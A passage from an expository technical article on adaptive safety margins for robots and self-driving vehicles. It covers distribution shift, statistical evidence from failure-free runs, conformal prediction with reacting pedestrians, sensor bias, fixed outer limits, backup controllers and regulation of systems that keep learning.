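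### Where the shift comes from

The machine can change, as when brakes wear or a drone picks up a parcel. The surroundings can change while the machine stays the same. For planning among other road users, *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms as possible causes. The updated boundary can also cause a shift itself, by sending the machine into new states or by changing how people and other robots respond to it. Each kind of shift breaks a different premise:

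| Source of the shift | Premise it breaks | What relies on that premise |
|---|---|---|
| The machine changes | Unknown constants and actuator limits stay the same | Adaptive laws, replayed data, parameter ranges that only narrow |
| The surroundings change | The disturbance is a fixed function of the state, or errors are exchangeable | Gaussian-process bounds, conformal margins |
| The boundary admits new states | The kernel or formula is right where there are no data | Learned disturbance models, learned safety values |
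| The boundary changes others' behaviour | The surroundings do not react to the filter | Margins calibrated on earlier runs |

The choice of formula matters most when the safe region expands to include new states. Schoellig and colleagues note that Bayesian linear regression becomes overconfident if the chosen functions don't suit the real dynamics. For example, a straight line may fit the air's push on a drone well between 1 and 2 m above the floor. The error appears only when the region expands to let the drone descend to 20 cm, where the push rises steeply.

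Different shifts can look the same in the data. If a vehicle stops half a metre late, the floor may be wet or the brake pads may be worn. If the pads are worn but the program classifies the cause as a wet floor, it may widen the region again on the next dry day, when the worn pads will still weaken the brakes.

Brakes can weaken at any moment, but the program controls when the boundary moves, so it can allow for the resulting shift in advance.

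### No failures so far

The usual argument for widening is that the machine has had no failures, so the margin is larger than necessary and the program may reduce it. Suppose the filter plans every stop to end 4 m short of a wall. After 1,000 runs in which the vehicle never hit the wall, the operator wants to reduce the margin to 3 m.

By the calculation used to certify whole runs, 1,000 independent runs without a failure at a 4 m margin show with 95% confidence that the failure rate at that margin is below about 0.3% under the same conditions. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 runs a day could still have 30 failures a day. Supporting a stricter claim takes far more data, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists extensive mileage requirements as the drawback of relying on failure-free miles. RAND researchers calculated in 2016 that showing a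 fatality rate no higher than that of American drivers would take 275 million miles without a fatality.

A series of runs without failures does not show that the margin is excessive, because a margin of exactly the right size also produces no failures. Suppose that in one run in 500, a patch of oil makes the vehicle overrun its stopping point by 3.5 m. With a 4 m margin it never hits the wall, but with a 3 m margin it would hit the wall about twice in 1,000 runs. A log that records only whether each run succeeded would be identical for this 4 m margin and for one that is too large. The runs also provide no direct evidence about the strip of floor between 3 and 4 m from the wall, which the vehicle has entered only during overruns.

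The adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues relies on a version of this inference. Once enough correct predictions have raised its level above 1, the filter sets the margin to zero and leaves only its fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues justify this by saying that such a record shows the safety estimate is currently accurate. However, the adaptive conformal bound limits only the average miss rate.

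The filter's own interventions make the record harder to interpret. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. An assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model used. A program that instead counts every safe outcome as evidence that the margin is too large may remove the interventions that kept the vehicle safe.

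Salako and Muhammad also apply the evidence only to the conditions and software version that produced it. In their example, they count only decisions made in daytime city driving on dry roads at 10 to 15 m/s, so a decision at 15.1 m/s belongs to another category. They show that an assessor who can't tell needless interventions from missed hazards in the logs can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when trying to be conservative.

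Prior knowledge can justify applying old evidence to new conditions, but it has to be stated explicitly. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when testing produces few or no failures, a Bayesian conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions made beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore takes the lowest confidence that results from any prior distribution consistent with a few stated beliefs.

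*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer operation in the same city. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the failure probability in each season is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would give.

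This method requires good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. It can't justify reducing the margin from 4 to 3 m, because a smaller margin is normally worse when everything else is unchanged.

### What would justify the extra metre

Physical knowledge can justify applying data from the old margin to the new one. Suppose the program has recorded how far each of the 1,000 stops overran, and the worst overrun was 60 cm. If the floor is a single concrete slab up to the wall, moving the planned stopping point by a metre shouldn't change the overruns. The probability that the next one exceeds 60 cm is then at most 1 in 1,001, and a 3 m margin is more than enough. This conclusion depends on the measured overruns and the claim about the floor, and the absence of collisions adds almost no support.

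The learned controller must also approach the new stopping point the same way it approached the old one. If it uses the extra metre to arrive faster, it may overrun the new point by more than it overran the old one.

A limit on how quickly conditions vary is a weaker assumption than constant conditions, but it may be enough. If braking strength is 2 m/s² at the 4 m line and falls by at most 0.2 m/s² per metre, it is at least 1.8 m/s² at the 3 m line. The filter can then open the strip if it reserves 4.4 m instead of 4 m for a stop from 4 m/s. As with the smoothness constant in safe exploration, data from outside the strip can't confirm this limit, and an oil patch with a sharp edge violates it.

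Without such knowledge, the operator has to test the smaller margin directly. Another 1,000 failure-free runs at 3 m would give the same 0.3% bound there. Salako and Muhammad describe *confidence bootstrapping*, a staged approach by Bishop and colleagues. It limits exposure at first and uses safe operation at each stage to support predictions about a limited period ahead. For a moving boundary, this would mean opening a small part of the strip at a time.

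### When an update changes how others behave

Suppose a car keeps a large margin from a pedestrian, who therefore walks straight on. The car's prediction errors are then small, and so is a conformal margin calculated from them. With this smaller margin, the car passes closer next time, the pedestrian steps aside, and the errors grow.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this reaction before each update. In each episode $j$, the car repeats one plan $\pi_j$ many times and records the pedestrian's paths. The score of a run is the largest distance between the actual and the predicted path. The program uses these scores to calculate a conformal radius $q_j$ for a 90% target. With 1,000 runs, it takes the 939th smallest score instead of the 900th to allow for chance in the sample.

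The radius $q_j$ is valid for the plan that produced the data but not for the next plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore use *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which keeps its guarantee when something alters the data by up to a known amount. Here the change of plan plays the adversary. If the pedestrian's path shifts by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the plan, the next radius must satisfy

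$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|.$$

This is circular, because the new plan depends on the new radius. The program can search for a solution numerically. Alternatively, it can assume that the plan changes by at most $L_U$ per unit of radius. With $\kappa = \beta L_U < 1$, the smallest radius that is certain to satisfy the condition is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & q_j \le r_j\\[2mm] \dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & q_j > r_j.\end{cases}$$

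A smaller radius lets the car pass closer to the pedestrian, so reducing the radius expands the operating region. With $\kappa = 0.25$, if the current radius is 2 m and the data support 1 m, the program reduces it only to 1.2 m, leaving 20 cm to allow for the pedestrian's reaction. If the current radius is 1 m and the data require 1.2 m, the program increases it to 1.27 m. The formula therefore expands the region by less than the data support and contracts it by more than the measured shortfall.

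The method needs an initial radius already known to be safe. If a plan satisfying the constraints exists, at least 90% of runs in each later episode are safe, with 95% confidence over the draw of calibration data. This guarantee has up to a 5% chance of failing in each episode. Over 20 episodes these chances can add up to 100%, so the theorem gives no joint guarantee for all 20.

Safety in each episode does not imply that the radius settles. The proof of convergence assumes that some radius $r^*$ reproduces itself, meaning that the errors under its plan require exactly that radius. Apart from sampling error, the distance to $r^*$ then changes by a factor of at most

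$$\frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

per episode. This is below 1 only if $\kappa < 1/3$. Simply adopting the latest $q_j$ would converge for any $\kappa$ below 1, so the allowance that protects each episode makes the proven condition for convergence stricter.

In the first simulation, the radius fell from a large initial value and settled at about 0.78 in the simulation's units, while coverage remained at its target. Margins based on a single calibration settled at about 0.54 and failed to cover the pedestrian's path in nearly every run, because the pedestrian reacted to the closer car. Recalibrating in each episode without the allowance also brought coverage close to zero in the early episodes, before it recovered. The simulation demonstrates mistaken widening, in which data from a cautious policy seemed to justify a bolder one.

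Missed coverage doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, though. The simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car, which tends to increase the distance between them. A pedestrian who steps into the gap would be a harder test. The car is also driftless, meaning it stops when its control inputs are zero.

The theory's weak point is its constants. The calculated bound $\beta$ grows exponentially with the plan's length, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating it from trials at a finite set of radii. Their proof that $L_U$ exists assumes a convex planning problem, but keeping a minimum distance from a pedestrian is not a convex constraint. A slightly larger radius could make the car pass behind the pedestrian instead of in front, which changes the plan abruptly.

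The second simulation flew one drone among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m, and the drone made better progress towards its goal than under the simpler rules. This run used $\kappa = 0.6$, which is outside the convergence condition and gives a general factor of 3. But for updates that reduce the radius, the proof gives the smaller factor $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, here 0.75, which is consistent with the observed convergence. All the compared rules were safe in every run, so the experiment shows a gain in efficiency but doesn't show that the allowance prevented collisions. The program also used the largest of five separately calculated radii. If each radius covers its own drone 90% of the time, that alone guarantees only that all five are covered together at least 50% of the time.

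In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) recalibrate repeatedly without a safety allowance for each update. They blend the old and new margins and prove convergence if the combined sensitivity of the calibration and the planner is below 1. Their safety guarantee applies to the margin at which the process settles. The table compares calibrating once with calibrating repeatedly, using the same total number of calibration runs:

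| Method | Two agents: misses (target 15%) | Two agents: success | Three agents: misses (target 10%) | Three agents: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrate repeatedly | 12.35% | 96.5% | 11.03% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrate and retrain the predictor | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two agents, where it sometimes caused deadlock, and far too optimistic with three. An engineer therefore can't assume that ignoring the reaction always errs in the same direction. With three agents, recalibration without retraining stopped after four rounds, but its margins began changing again when Binny and Dixit ran it for longer.

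In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study predictors whose use changes the data, such as a lending rule that affects who later defaults. They call the feedback *L-sensitive* if the data distribution changes by at most $L$ times the change in the predictor. They prove that, for $L \ge 1$, no method with a finite number of samples can guarantee coverage at equilibrium in every such environment, unless it makes the useless prediction that anything may happen.

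The proof constructs two environments that produce almost identical data under any given predictor but drift to opposite equilibria as retraining continues, so the available samples aren't enough to distinguish them. When $L$ is below 1, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 times the usual number at $L = 0.5$ and 100 times at $L = 0.9$. The result concerns prediction and the worst case over environments, so it doesn't show that a particular robot will fail. $L$ and $\kappa$ measure different things, so their thresholds aren't directly comparable.

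### Late, forgotten and false evidence

Even a program that checks for shift needs time to detect it. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay can't be much shorter than

$$\frac{\ln N}{D},$$

where $N$ is the average number of observations between false alarms and $D$ measures how clearly one observation distinguishes the new conditions from the old. For normally distributed noise, $D$ is the square of the change divided by twice the noise variance.

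Suppose each full stop gives a measurement of braking strength with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², and the operator accepts one false alarm in 10,000 stops. If the brakes weaken from 2 to 1.6 m/s², detecting the change takes about ten full stops. A vehicle that uses the whole estimated region hits the wall on the first stop. Gentle stops don't help detect the change, because the vehicle can brake at 1 m/s² under either limit. The fan flight test had a better outcome because the disturbance grew gradually as the drone descended.

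Discarding old data shortens the delay but also removes records of rare hazards. If a program keeps data from only the last 1,000 runs and a hazard occurs once in 2,000, the data will contain no example of it about 61% of the time. A neural network that trains continuously on recent data can also lose rare cases. Even keeping all the data doesn't help if the margin is the 95th percentile of past errors, since that margin may not cover a hazard that affects fewer than 5% of runs.

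More data can't correct a biased sensor. If an accelerometer reads 10% too high, the program estimates a braking strength of 2.2 m/s² instead of the true 2 m/s², and reserves 3.64 m to stop before a wall from 4 m/s. The vehicle needs 4 m, so it hits the wall at 1.2 m/s. Averaging over many stops reduces the random error in the estimate but leaves the 10% bias. Prediction errors don't reveal the bias either if the program calculates them from the same accelerometer.

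An attacker who can alter measurements could deliberately cause the controller to widen its safe region wrongly, by making conditions look milder or more predictable than they are. Adaptation makes this worse because a wrong estimate can persist after the false measurements stop. In a 2012 field test, a team at the University of Texas at Austin used false satellite-navigation signals to make a small helicopter drone descend, although that test involved a false position and not an adaptive safe region. Robust conformal prediction helps only while the alteration stays below the assumed size, and comparing independent sensors helps only if the attacker can't mislead them all.

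### Limiting the damage

A *fixed outer limit* is a boundary that learning can never move. The program may adjust the estimated region inside it but cannot expand beyond it. Suppose the vehicle can really brake at only 1 m/s², but a faulty estimator reports 8 m/s². An outer limit then caps the estimate that the filter may use:

| Highest estimate allowed | Distance at which braking starts from 4 m/s | Result |
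|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 m | Hits the wall at 3.7 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 4 m | Hits the wall at 2.8 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s² | 5 m | Hits the wall at 2.4 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 8 m | Stops in time |

Only the strictest limit prevents the collision, but it gives up all the space that adaptation was meant to recover. A looser limit reduces the damage from a gross error or an attack, but it does not make every state inside it safe. Even the strictest limit can fail if the deceleration the brakes can provide falls below 1 m/s².

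*Fast contraction with slow expansion* limits oscillation, and it also suits the fact that widening the region by mistake is more dangerous than tightening it by mistake. The update by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues has this property. At $\kappa = 0.6$, it closes 62.5% of the gap when it widens the region and moves by 250% of the gap when it tightens it. But waiting longer before an expansion helps only if the machine collects relevant evidence in the meantime, and an hour of gentle driving, for example, does not test the brakes. The asymmetry also wastes space when estimates are noisy. If estimates of braking deceleration vary between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s² and the program immediately adopts every low value, it tends to reserve about 4.4 m for a stop that needs 4 m.

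Evidence can also become outdated. If the brakes' maximum deceleration falls by at most 0.1 m/s² a month, a measurement of 2 m/s² guarantees only 1.7 m/s² three months later, so the filter should reserve 4.7 m for a stop from 4 m/s unless it has newer data. Because this contraction is predictable, the program can make it while the vehicle is parked. The rule covers gradual wear at a known rate but not a sudden leak. The filter should keep records of hazards longer than records of success, because if it discarded all data after six months, it could lose its data on ice just before the next winter.

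A simple, verified backup controller limits the effects of a learning error. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally operates the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to a simple controller before the machine leaves the region where the simple controller can still recover it. Sha's 2001 article on the approach gives the example of the Boeing 777, with sophisticated primary flight controls and a secondary controller based on those of the older 747. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar structure for self-driving cars, in which a checker can reject the main system's proposal and switch to a fallback.

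An adaptive filter therefore needs two boundaries, an inner one that learning moves and a fixed one around the backup's recovery region. If the recovery region is correct, widening the inner boundary by mistake causes more switches to the backup but no collision. Worn brakes violate that condition because they also weaken the backup, and a biased sensor can cause the decision module to choose wrongly. The backup also needs separate verification, which the learned safe policy of Huriot and colleagues lacks.

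### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators generally approve either a fixed system or a fixed plan for changing it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers freeze before approval, which excludes models that keep learning in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI roadmap also distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. For medical devices, a 2022 US law lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

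The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system continues to learn. An adaptive boundary with a fixed outer limit and a documented update rule fits this approach better than one that may expand without limit. The rules don't specify how much weight to give earlier evidence after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make this criticism of "substantial equivalence" in US device regulation and "proven-in-use" arguments in industrial and automotive standards. They say that assessors often reuse all the old evidence or discard it.
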